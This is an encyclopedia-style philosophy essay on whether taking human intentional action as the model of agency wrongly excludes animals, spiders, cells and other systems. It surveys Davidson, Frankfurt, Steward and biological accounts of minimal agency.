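# Human-centred bias in attributing agency: what a notion of agency modelled on humans can miss

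## What agency means and how the human case became its model

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about whether it applies only to people or also to dogs, spiders, bacteria and computer programs. Philosophers have mostly explained acting through one example, an adult human being who does something for a reason. Critics think this example has made other agents hard to recognise, while its defenders think that without it the word would soon apply to everything that moves.

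Philosophers and AI researchers met in Montreal on 22 May 2026 to find out whether they mean the same thing by "agency". IVADO, a consortium for AI research and its responsible adoption, organised the symposium. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that participants asked whether human agency should be the benchmark for nonhuman and artificial systems. Philosophers have often put reflective self-awareness and autonomy at the centre of agency, and some participants wondered whether that describes agency in general or one culture's idea of a person. Several wanted to study other forms of agency on their own terms.

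Two of the day's speakers unintentionally showed how hard it is to discuss agency without using humans as the benchmark. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, argued that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, whereas AI systems pursue goals that other people assign to them. Jeff Sebo of New York University warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape human ends too. Sebo's warning still relies on the human benchmark. It works because everybody already counts humans as agents despite those influences.

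### Acting and merely happening

The distinction underneath all this is an everyday one. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, illustrates it with the start of a morning. Someone practising the violin wakes him. He gets up, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Getting up and shaving are things he did; waking to the violin and stumbling are things that happened to him. (He also counts the spill as something he did, though he hardly set out to do it.)

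The distinction is hard to turn into a definition. Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* that "the capacity to do things" tells us almost nothing, and that "the capacity to make things happen" is too broad because it includes the sun, which causes sunburn. He declines to define agency and uses such phrases as placeholders until the inquiry is further along.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a series of cases: a fire burns a log, ants build a nest, a cat stalks a bird, and a person knits a sweater. One could say that agency starts with the ants, or that agency, or at least the kind worth philosophers' time, starts with the person. Philosophers since at least Plato and Aristotle have singled out the gap between the cat and the person, because they took intentional human action to be the work of reason. Not all traditions share this view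 of human action. On some readings of the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, Butcher Ding acts best when he stops thinking about what he is doing.

### The standard conception

Two twentieth-century philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, gave the old emphasis on reason its modern form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, their work established a "standard conception" of action that makes two claims. The first is that intentional action, meaning something done on purpose, is more basic than action. Anything else we do counts as action only because it derives from something we do on purpose. The second is that acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson thought these were the same thing, but most philosophers now hold only that intentional actions are typically done for reasons.

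The usual illustration is a person who comes home and turns on a light, which alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Davidson, who told the story in 1963 with himself at the switch and a "prowler" in the house, held that she does alert the burglar, even though she doesn't mean to. On his account, flipping the switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room, and alerting the prowler are descriptions of a single event. Because she did it intentionally under at least one of these descriptions, it is her action under all of them. Alvin Goldman held instead that turning on the light generates a further action, the alerting. They disagreed about how many actions took place, but both counted the alerting as something she did only because she turned on the light intentionally.

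Davidson tested the idea with three cases of spilled coffee. If I tip out my cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is my action. If I tip it out on purpose but believe that it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, because I intentionally spilled what was in the cup, even though I did not intentionally spill coffee. If you jiggle my hand and the coffee spills, we may still say that I spilled it, but I was not the agent, because the spill cannot be described as anything I did on purpose.

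This leads easily to the standard conception of agency, on which a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally. On this view, unintentional actions derive from intentional ones, so a creature that never does anything on purpose does not act at all.

The standard conception does not mention human beings. Any restriction to humans comes from a further premise about who can act on purpose, such as Davidson's view that beliefs and desires require language. Who counts as an agent also depends on the word "intentional", which Ferrero reads in two ways. In the weak sense, it means little more than goal-directed, perhaps with some inner picture of the goal, and a dog chasing a ball qualifies. In the strong sense, it requires understanding one's goals as goals, knowing what one is doing in a special first-hand way, planning, and being ready to give reasons. The standard conception includes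 many animals on the weak sense but excludes most of them, and probably infants, on the strong one. A writer who argues for the conception using the weak sense and then applies it using the strong one excludes the dog without having argued that it does not act.

### The standard theory

According to the standard theory, an action is intentional because the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. This is a separate claim from the standard conception.

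Davidson's 1963 version begins with a "primary reason", which pairs an attitude in favour of some kind of action (wanting it, valuing it, feeling bound to do it) with a belief that the action is of that kind. He argued that the primary reason causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action illustrates why with the example of Larry, who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. We then need to explain why the haircut was the reason he went, while the soda was only a reason he had. Davidson proposed that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go. Philosophers who reject causal accounts have looked for the difference elsewhere, for instance in what the person would have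 done had one of the attractions been missing.

It is hard to specify what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not let go on purpose, and arguably he did nothing. Many philosophers have tried to explain what goes wrong in such cases, often by requiring that the mental states guide the movement throughout. Davidson doubted that a complete analysis was possible.

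Anscombe accepted the standard conception but not the standard theory. She agreed that action has to be understood through intentional action, but she explained intentional action by the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, whereas Davidson explained it by prior mental causes. One can also accept the theory for intentional action and deny that all agency is intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency notes that the theory is then compatible with simpler kinds of agency, including the minimal agency, without mental representation, that some philosophers find in bacteria. So a critic who shows that some organism acts without any inner state representing its goal has refuted the standard conception, but not the standard theory, as long as its supporters never offered it as an account of all agency.

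### From agents to persons

In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor turned attention to something narrower still, in essays that Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*.

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt argues that a creature is a person if it has second-order volitions, which are desires about which of its desires should move it to act. Many animals have desires, he wrote, and some may even deliberate, but humans also have desires about their desires. He compares two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates the craving and wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. The other follows whichever desire is stronger and does not care which it is. Frankfurt calls the second addict a "wanton", a term he also applies to very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but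 he never asks whether he wants to have that desire.

Taylor thought that desires about desires were not enough. Someone may sensibly put off lunch to swim first and eat afterwards, without judging either desire worthier. Taylor contrasts this with a person who refuses to run away because it would be cowardly. She refuses because of her idea of the sort of person she ought to be, and would do so even if running away meant giving up nothing else she wanted. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. He says his dog "evaluates" a beefsteak but cannot evaluate its own desires, and he thinks that without this capacity it cannot be a partner in the human kind of friendship or love. A later paper, *What is human agency?* (1985), opens by asking what we attribute to ourselves as agents and would not attribute to animals.

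Neither Frankfurt nor Taylor denied that animals act. Frankfurt's wantons are agents, and Taylor counts the higher animals among the "subjects of action and desire". Frankfurt also insisted that "person" is not the name of a species, so a nonhuman could be a person and some humans might not be. Watson objects that a second-order desire is only one more desire, with no special authority unless the person already identifies with it. But Frankfurt and Taylor influenced the study of agency by changing the topic. Much of the philosophy of agency now deals with what Ferrero calls "full-blooded" agency, the kind that belongs to beings who make long-term plans and answer to one another for what they do. He warns that the contributors to his handbook often use "agency" to mean only this kind.

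In 1978 Frankfurt himself argued in the opposite direction, observing that spiders also sometimes move their legs and sometimes merely have them moved. According to the reconstruction in the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, the contrast between acting and mere happening is the same in a spider's life as in a human life, but spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in either. If that is right, the standard conception is wrong about humans as well as spiders.

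One reply to this argument is that spiders may have intentions of some sort, a possibility that *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises with a reading on spider cognition. Another is that the two contrasts may be merely alike, in which case human action can depend on intention while a spider's depends on something simpler. The second reply looks stronger, but anyone who gives it admits that there is a kind of agency the standard conception does not describe.

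### Two biases

Anthropocentric bias is judging other beings by human standards without justification. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human traits to other beings without enough evidence. Both are faults in the reasons for a judgement, so the judgement itself may still be true.

Mylius, in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, describes how the anthropocentric error can arise. A researcher studies something in humans, such as human language, and names it without the word "human". After a while everyone forgets the omission. Then somebody looks for "language" in dogs or birds, does not find the human version, and concludes that they have none. Mylius calls this in many ways the inverse of anthropomorphism, since it denies that animals have something because their form of it differs from the human one. The same could happen to "agency" if readers of the literature on full-blooded agency forget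 the qualifier "full-blooded".

Guarding against anthropomorphic bias, the error of wrongly attributing a capacity, does not also protect against anthropocentric bias, the error of wrongly denying one, or vice versa. For example, a dog owner might see a lowered head and be sure that the dog feels guilty about the sofa, yet also hold that dogs cannot really communicate because they do not speak in sentences. The belief about guilt is anthropomorphic bias if the lowered head is the only evidence for it, and the belief about communication is anthropocentric bias if the owner has no argument for making sentences the test.

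### Three jobs for the human case

Using humans as a point of comparison is not by itself a bias. Mylius argues that thinking that begins from humans is neither good nor bad in itself, though it limits what we can see if we have no other way of thinking. Human inquirers must also always rely on human senses. Whether the comparison becomes a bias depends on the role the human case plays, and it can play at least three.

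The human case can define agency. "Agent" then means a being that does what humans do when they act for reasons. Once we know that a spider does nothing of the kind, it follows that the spider is not an agent, and only an argument about the definition could change that conclusion, not more observation of spiders.

The human case can set the standard of evidence for agency even when the definition is broader. Someone might define agency as goal-directed behaviour, which tends to reach the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. If they accept only a human-like performance as evidence, such as an explanation in words, a creature could fail their test while meeting their definition.

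The human case can instead be the starting point of a search for what agency requires. Ferrero takes a person raising an arm, lists the features of the case, and asks which of them agency needs. It seems to need a goal. It may not need the agent to bring about a change, because a sailor who lets the wind carry the boat and stands ready to correct the course is also exercising agency. The search may end with a notion of agency that fits many other creatures, and bias enters only if it stops before the unnecessary features have been removed.

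Much of the dispute depends on whether people use the human case as a standard that other agents must meet or as a starting point for studying agency. Critics who say human agency is not the standard for everything else may be right, and so may defenders who reply that we have no clearer case to begin from, because the critics object to the first use and the defenders support the second.

Defenders of the human reference point hold that intentional action, as we know it in ourselves, gives the idea of agency its content. Others ground agency in living organisms, which must regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to stay alive. Pluralists hold that agency comes in several kinds or degrees, and that human agency is one of them.

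## The case for taking human agency as the reference point

One can think that a study of agency should begin with humans without thinking that they are better than other animals, or even that they are the only agents. The four main arguments for using humans as the reference point concern the meaning of the word "agent", our evidence about acting, the danger that "agent" will apply to everything, and the practice of holding one another responsible. All four have some force, but none by itself shows that a dog or a spider does not act. Showing that requires something like Donald Davidson's argument that creatures without language have no beliefs.

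### Clear cases

People learn what "agent" means from examples, and a woman writing a cheque is about as clear an example as there is. If a biologist proposed a definition on which bacteria are agents and the woman is not, we would conclude that the biologist was defining something other than agency. We might disagree with a definition that included the woman and left out the bacteria, but we would still recognise it as a definition of agency. So any account of agency has to fit the human case, but whether it has to fit bacteria is an open question.

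Even philosophers who want to extend agency to simple organisms can start from human agency. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) looks for a basic kind of agency that humans might share with other organisms, perhaps even single-celled ones. He complains that action theory has concentrated on humans, and that philosophers who do count dogs and cats as agents usually stretch an account built for people. Yet he assumes that humans are agents, and he borrows some of his first requirements for agency from theories of human action because those are the most developed.

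The most striking features of the human case may not be part of what "agent" means. A robin is a clear example of a bird, but birds need not have red breasts. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, uses evidence from developmental psychology to argue that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early, before they have full concepts of belief or desire. If she is right, small children recognise agents without thinking of them as having beliefs and desires, and a cat crossing the room may be as clear a case to them as a parent. The argument from clear cases still rules out any account that excludes humans, but it leaves open whether acting for reasons is what makes humans agents.

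### Acting from the inside

Often we cannot tell from a movement alone whether it is an action. The teaching notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* illustrate this with silent films, in which Buster Keaton falling on purpose can look like a man falling by accident. Coordination is not enough to tell us either, because someone being swung on a rope by others may move in as orderly a way as someone who is swinging. But the man who fell usually knows whether he did it on purpose, without having to watch the film.

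People can also tell us why they acted. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* describes Ayesha and Beatrice, who both run for a bus. Ayesha runs to reach the stop before the bus leaves, while Beatrice runs so that the driver will see that she wants to get on and will wait. Both intend to run to the stop, and they may have the same beliefs about what running could achieve, but their reasons differ. We can learn those reasons by asking them, which we cannot do with a dog. Human action is therefore our best evidence about acting, because we can watch it, do it ourselves and ask other people about it.

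This evidence is much stronger for deliberate action than for the rest of what people do. The philosopher Kent Bach pointed out in 1978 that people scratch an itch or duck under a flying object without necessarily intending to. Other philosophers argue that skilled drivers and jazz improvisers respond to the situation without deliberating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they conclude that we can explain such skills without appealing to mental representations, the inner states that stand for how things are or how the agent wants them to be. Defenders of the standard theory reply that these skills usually serve some longer-term goal, such as getting home, and that a full explanation must include that goal.

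The reply works well for driving but less well for ducking. Michael Bratman, whose own account of human agency centres on plans, thought it unclear whether a general intention to protect oneself from flying objects could explain such cases. If ducking is still an action, a study of agency that relies on people's reasons will miss some human actions too.

We can also know what acting is like for us without knowing what acting requires. Astronomers have learned a lot about stars from the sun because it is close, but they still count bigger objects as stars. Similarly, it makes sense to study human action first because it is familiar, but that familiarity does not justify expecting every other agent to resemble us.

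### A word for everything

In a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, because we can say that things act on one another whenever they affect one another. Some social theorists use "agency", or a related term, in roughly this way. The French sociologist Bruno Latour took the term "actant" from the study of narrative, where it means a role that a human character may or may not fill. The Critical Posthumanism Network quotes his definition of an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". The political theorist Diana Coole speaks of "agentic capacity", which a thing has if it can affect the course of events. Jane Bennett, also a political theorist, describes food, storms and metals as acting like "quasi agents", whose power always depends on the other bodies and forces around them. In *All Things Act*, the Center for Process Studies presents a book whose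 author treats agency as the work of networks rather than a capacity of individuals.

If "agency" has only this broad sense, it cannot distinguish Davidson's shaving from his stumbling on his clumsy morning, and that is the distinction philosophers of action wanted to explain. The rug that tripped him is an actant because it made a difference to what happened. Davidson is an actant too, both when he shaves and when he stumbles, since both have effects.

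The American philosopher Theodore Schatzki defends the importance of the narrower notion in a 2025 essay called *Agency*. *What is a useful notion of agency, after all?*, a report by TSElosophers, a philosophy of science reading group at the Turku School of Economics in Finland, sets out his position. Schatzki accepts that people now use "agency" for almost anything a person or thing does that has an effect, but he holds that its richest form is intentional agency, which is uniquely human. He also accepts that humans and other things often produce effects together, in what he calls a nexus, but he insists that humans often play a distinctive part in it and that it remains a collection of separate things, each with its own doings. For example, a nurse, a drip and an alarm may together keep a patient alive. On Schatzki's view, we can still ask what each contributed and say that only the nurse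 intended to keep the patient alive.

Some members of the Turku group wanted him to go further and restrict the word to beings capable of intentional agency. If agency is just doing or effecting, they asked, why not use those words? Others defended the broader notion, and one objected that humanists take the special status of human agency for granted instead of testing it. Gherardi (2025) also takes the posthumanist side in *What is the Place of the Human Being in Practice Theories?*, arguing for moving the human subject away from the centre of the study of practices.

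Latour could fairly answer that he was not trying to distinguish shaving from stumbling. If the aim is to trace everything that contributed to an outcome, leaving out the rug would be a mistake. A problem arises when someone calls a storm an agent in this broad sense and then draws a conclusion about it that holds only for agents in the narrow sense. Preventing this requires some limit on the narrow sense, but the limit need not be based on humans. Requiring agents to pursue goals, or to be alive, would exclude rugs and storms just as well.

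### Answering for what one does

When we say that a person did something, we often ask them to justify it. Blaming them makes sense only if they could have understood a reason not to do it and acted on that reason. Adult humans plainly have these capacities, and we know of no equally clear case. *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) ties agency itself to this practice of justification, on the grounds that agency is shaped by our relationships with others who can interpret and respond to our reasons.

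Critics of human-centred thinking also rely on human agency. In *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, Willert and Knudsen note that these critics make moral demands, such as ending injustice towards other species or limiting climate change, and ask who could be the audience for these demands if not humans. The Critical Posthumanism Network replies that broadening agency does not absolve humans of responsibility and may strengthen their sense of connection with other beings. But holding humans responsible means accepting that they have a special position among all the things that make a difference, because they can be asked to change what they do.

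Willert and Knudsen nevertheless keep answerability separate from agency. On their account, a moral agent must be both an agent and a fit target of praise and blame. They count dogs, bats, snails and corporations as agents, since dogs can bite and corporations can file lawsuits. A dog that bites the postman has done something but isn't answerable for it, and the same goes for a toddler who throws a cup. Answerability is therefore a reason to use humans as the reference point for responsibility. It would be a reason to use them as the reference point for all agency only if every agent had to be responsible, and the dog and the toddler suggest otherwise.

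### Davidson's argument from language

To exclude animals, a defender has to show that they lack something acting requires. Davidson argues in *Rational Animals* (1982) that creatures without language have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If acting requires the ability to act intentionally, and acting intentionally requires such states, then these creatures do not act.

He begins with a story that Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher, told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog does not see this, runs on to the oak, rears up and paws at the trunk. Most of us would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

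Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe when we say it believes the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? It is hard to know what would settle the question. Davidson adds that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but without a good number of them we have no grounds for saying that the belief is about a tree. He thinks a dog's behaviour is not rich enough to reveal such a network of beliefs.

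There are at least two replies to this step. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts. It may try one way of reaching a goal, fail, and try another, so its behaviour depends on how its perceptions and intentions fit together and is not a fixed response to what it perceives. If so, the dog may have a network, though a smaller one than ours. The other reply is that "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak" may be a poor translation of a real belief, because "oak" and "tree" imply a lot that the dog does not know. Many two-year-olds who say that the cat is in the tree do not know that trees need soil, either.

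Davidson did not think that the network settled the matter, so he added a further argument. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. A creature that has desires, intentions or any other attitude of this kind has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

The conclusion follows if these premises are true, and few people would dispute that a creature with desires and intentions also has beliefs. The claim that believers need the concept of belief is much more surprising. Davidson supports it with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the man has to notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so needs a belief about a belief.

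Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the idea with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and spread its pollen. A man fooled by a plant in this way could discover that his belief was false. According to the notes, the wasp simply behaves as it does, with no belief to be mistaken about.

Davidson then connects the concept of belief with language. To have the concept, a creature must understand that things may not be as it takes them to be. He thinks creatures acquire this idea by communicating about a world they share. When two of them respond to the same object and to each other's responses, each has something to check its own response against. He compares this to judging distance, where someone who could never move would lack the second line of sight needed to tell how far away an object is. Davidson admitted that he could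 not prove communication is the only way to acquire the idea, but he could not think of another.

Roskies objects that "the concept of belief" can mean more than one thing. In a demanding sense, someone has the concept only if they can pass a false-belief test, in which a child must predict what a person who is mistaken about the facts will do. Many psychologists think children cannot do this until about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. On this evidence, a creature can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which contradicts one of Davidson's premises. Some later studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If those studies are right, the concept does not require language, and a different premise of Davidson's fails instead.

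In a more modest sense, having the concept only means understanding that the world may not be as one takes it to be. Davidson's use of surprise suggests he meant this sense. But Roskies argues that infants can be surprised before they have language. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

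Davidson's defenders could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. The infants may have detected something unexpected without thinking that they had been wrong. This is a reasonable doubt about the experiment. But Davidson used surprise to explain what having the concept of belief involves, and if surprise requires the thought "my belief was false", it no longer gives us an independent way to find out who has the concept.

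Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument looks sound only if its key term changes meaning partway through. Believers plausibly need the concept in the modest sense, and plausibly only language users have it in a demanding sense, but it does not follow that believers need language. She has shown that Davidson gives us too little reason to deny that animals have beliefs, though she does not claim to have shown that they do.

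Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued in 1997 that we are justified in ascribing mental representations, such as beliefs, to an animal if doing so best explains its behaviour. Davidson had already considered a similar suggestion. He pointed out that someone who does not know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The explanation may be convenient, but the missile has no such desire. Davidson thought we could keep explaining animals' behaviour by beliefs and desires, as long as we recognise that the explanation is richer than the behaviour requires.

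The missile example shows that a useful explanation can be false. But we reject the missile's "desire" because engineers can explain its behaviour better by describing a device that steers towards heat. Allen and Bekoff ask for the best explanation, so the missile is not a counterexample to their view. For some animal behaviour, too, a simpler explanation may be as good. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour we had attributed to a desire. Whether a drive can explain the behaviour of the dog at the oak depends on what else the dog does, for example whether it would search the maple after failing to find the cat. This has to be investigated animal by animal, and Davidson's general argument is not a substitute for that investigation.

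### The moderate version

A more modest defence, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, survives these objections. It holds that the standard theory describes one especially central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Alfred Mele, who defends the theory, adds that it is a theory of what it is to act intentionally and was never meant to distinguish humans from other agents.

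This concedes a good deal to the critics. Its supporters can no longer say that only beings that can act intentionally are agents, so they cannot exclude a spider merely by showing that it has no intentions. They also have to explain why intentional agency is the central kind. The reason is fairly obvious in law and ethics, where we want to know what people meant to do, but it is far from obvious that intentional agency is central for a biologist studying how organisms find food.

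Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher at the French research organisation CNRS, argues in *Agency* (2026) that starting from intentional agency also makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. It is easier to say what a spider lacks compared with a person than to say what it has that makes it an agent. Unless the moderate defender can explain the latter, it is unclear why the two kinds share a name. Some philosophers try to connect them by starting from human action. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency*, a Cambridge thesis, adapts Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action to animals by focusing on how one part of an activity serves as a means to another. A cat crouches in order to stalk, and stalks in order to catch the bird, whether or not it could tell us so.

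### Spiders and the power to refrain

Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action* compares a spider making its way along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by strings he has tied to them. The first spider controls its leg movements, and they have a purpose for it. Frankfurt concluded that an account of acting should not rely on the "distinctive higher faculties" that people use when they act. He proposed instead that behaviour is action when the agent guides it.

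That raises the problem of what guidance is and when it belongs to the agent. When a spider crosses its web, the structure of the web also guides its steps, much as a road guides a driver. If someone straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the wheels guide your legs, though you are not pedalling. Frankfurt needs the guidance to come from the agent, but what it means for guidance to come from the agent is close to what he was trying to explain. Even so, the spider is a problem for anyone who thinks acting depends on reasons, because we can tell its walking from its being moved without first deciding whether it has reasons.

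Experiments give some support to the reply that spiders may have intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* describes tests on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. The researchers put a *Portia* on top of a pole, from which it could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach the lure, it had to climb down, losing sight of the lure, and then choose the correct one of two other poles. Sometimes it had to walk past the wrong pole first, or head directly away from the lure. The spiders chose correctly significantly more often than not, although they had never used these routes. This is good evidence of planning, though perhaps not enough to establish intentions. If *Portia* did have intentions, the standard conception would survive Frankfurt's example, but *Portia* would be an agent, and Davidson's restriction to language users would fail.

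The American philosopher Tyler Burge allowed for agency without intentions in a different way. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and a book the following year, he developed the idea of "primitive agency". An organism has primitive agency when its behaviour comes from its "central behavioral capacities", even if it has no mental representations and therefore no beliefs or intentions.

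Burge's account depends heavily on the word "central". Pollon asks whether it could refer to a physical part of the organism, such as a cell's nucleus or an animal's central nervous system, and he tries to find a reading that fits Burge's examples of what is and is not action. He concludes that no observation could refute the account and that it is therefore trivial. That may be too harsh, since a definition can be useful even if no experiment could refute it. But a definition has to help us classify new cases, and "central" does not help much if we must already know which behaviour is the organism's own before we can apply the word.

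Steward gives a more definite test in The Philosophers' Magazine. An agent has two-way powers, which it can use or refrain from using in the same circumstances. A person who can raise her arm now can also leave it where it is. Steward contrasts this with rusting. We say that oxygen and water act on iron, but we could just as well say that the iron acts on them. None of them is more active than the others, and rusting simply happens under the right conditions. Following the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, she calls this a one-way power.

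Steward thinks that many animals have such powers. A dog can run after a stick or stop to urinate first. Instinct gives a spider the goal of catching prey, but the spider may still settle where to build its web or which route to take. She cites a *Portia* that two biologists watched in an Australian rainforest. After failing to lure another spider out of the middle of its web, the *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock above the web, and swung down on a thread to eat the other spider. This single observation is weaker evidence of planning than the experiments with poles, but it illustrates Steward's idea that an animal can choose how to pursue a goal it did not choose.

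A drawback of the test is that whether spiders act would depend partly on whether the universe is deterministic, since Steward doubts that anything could have two-way powers if earlier events settled everything that happens. Many philosophers would rather say that a spider acts even if the state of its nervous system determines which way it goes. They can keep her examples and drop the requirement that the spider could have done otherwise in exactly the same conditions, but they would then need another way to distinguish the spider from the rusting iron.

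Steward's test also leaves out plants. Her example is a green plant in sunlight, which cannot do anything but photosynthesise. That is a good reason to deny that photosynthesis is an action, but people cannot choose whether to digest their lunch either, and we still count them as agents. To show that plants are not agents, she would have to show that nothing else they do is up to them.

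## The case for grounding agency in living organisms

A plant must keep taking in matter and energy to stay alive. Many philosophers of biology think agency begins with this need, long before anything has reasons or makes choices. Where Steward asks whether a plant could refrain from photosynthesising, they would ask what photosynthesis does for the plant.

### Starting from biology

In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer distinguish two ways of studying cognition, by which they mean roughly the processes through which living things come to know the world. The two differ only in where they begin. An "anthropogenic" approach starts with the human mind and works down to a general idea of cognition, while a "biogenic" approach starts with what organisms must do to stay alive and works up to humans.

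Lyon and Keijzer argue mainly from the history of science. In the twentieth century, biologists made great advances in human genetics, development and physiology by experimenting on bacteria, yeast, worms and fruit flies. Cognitive scientists mostly went straight to human intelligence, which is about the hardest case. The theory of computing also began with people, since Alan Turing modelled his idealised computing machine on someone doing calculations by rule. His test of machine intelligence was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Lyon and Keijzer complain that after 150 years of scientific psychology, researchers still can't agree which creatures have cognition.

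Lyon and Keijzer's title refers to the violet Gram stain, which some bacteria retain and others do not. The stain revolutionised bacteriology, but it also encouraged scientists to treat what was mainly a difference in cell walls as a major natural division. Lyon and Keijzer think that starting from humans has a similar effect, because it makes reasoning easy to see but obscures humbler abilities, such as finding one's way around.

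The comparison with biology works less well for agency than for heredity. Geneticists could learn about human inheritance from fruit flies because nobody doubted that flies inherit traits from their parents. But people disagree about whether a bacterium acts, so we cannot just study agency in bacteria and apply the results to ourselves. Lyon and Keijzer's partial answer is that biologists often recognise a function by what it does for the organism. A leech's heart and a human heart evolved separately and look different, but both pump blood. If agency also does a job for organisms, we can look for whatever does that job in a bacterium.

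We would still have to say what the job is. In 1890 the American psychologist William James, drawing on observations of animals, suggested that the mark of a mind is pursuing future ends and choosing means to them. This also roughly describes agency, but "pursuing" and "choosing" need explaining. Since Lyon and Keijzer describe the two approaches as complementary, a defender of the human reference point can accept most of what they say. To go further, the biological side needs a definition of agency that does not mention minds.

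### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde sought a better definition of agency than those common in AI and robotics. A standard textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which doesn't explain what acting is. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for agency in its most basic form.

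The first condition is individuality, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them that way. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries, whereas the condition requires all of them to do so.

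The second condition is that the system must be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues call this interactional asymmetry, and they found it surprisingly hard to define. We might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. We might look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent lead to changes in its surroundings, but someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the cliff look the same to a physicist for all but a split second. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. They write this as follows:

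dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how the two interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state's change depends on both states. In the third, only the agent alters some of those conditions, p, during a limited time T. When the diver pushes off, she stops interacting with solid ground and starts interacting with gravity and air. From then on she falls like anything else, but the dive is still her action. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so two researchers could apply the equations to the same creature and disagree.

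The third condition, normativity, is that the system acts according to a norm or goal of its own, and so can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition because they cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not her actions because they serve no goal of hers.

The conditions apply to one interaction at a time. A kitten lying against its mother is an individual and benefits from getting warm, but the mother does the warming. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the kitten is therefore not an agent in that exchange, though it may be one later when it crawls towards her. This preserves the everyday distinction between what a creature does and what happens to it, without requiring the creature to have intentions.

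### A cell, a thermostat and a storm

*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) uses a simple model of an early cell to show how chemistry could meet the conditions. Inside the cell, molecule A turns into B and waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food to make two molecules of A, and the cycle begins again. The membrane molecules assemble themselves into a membrane that encloses these reactions.

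This cell meets the individuality condition because its own reactions produce the boundary that holds them together. It also has norms. Food must enter slowly enough that the cell does not burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle running, and these limits follow from how the cell works, not from what anybody wants from it. The cell is the source of its activity when its membrane adjusts how much food comes in, and more obviously when a cell swims towards food, but not when water merely seeps through the membrane.

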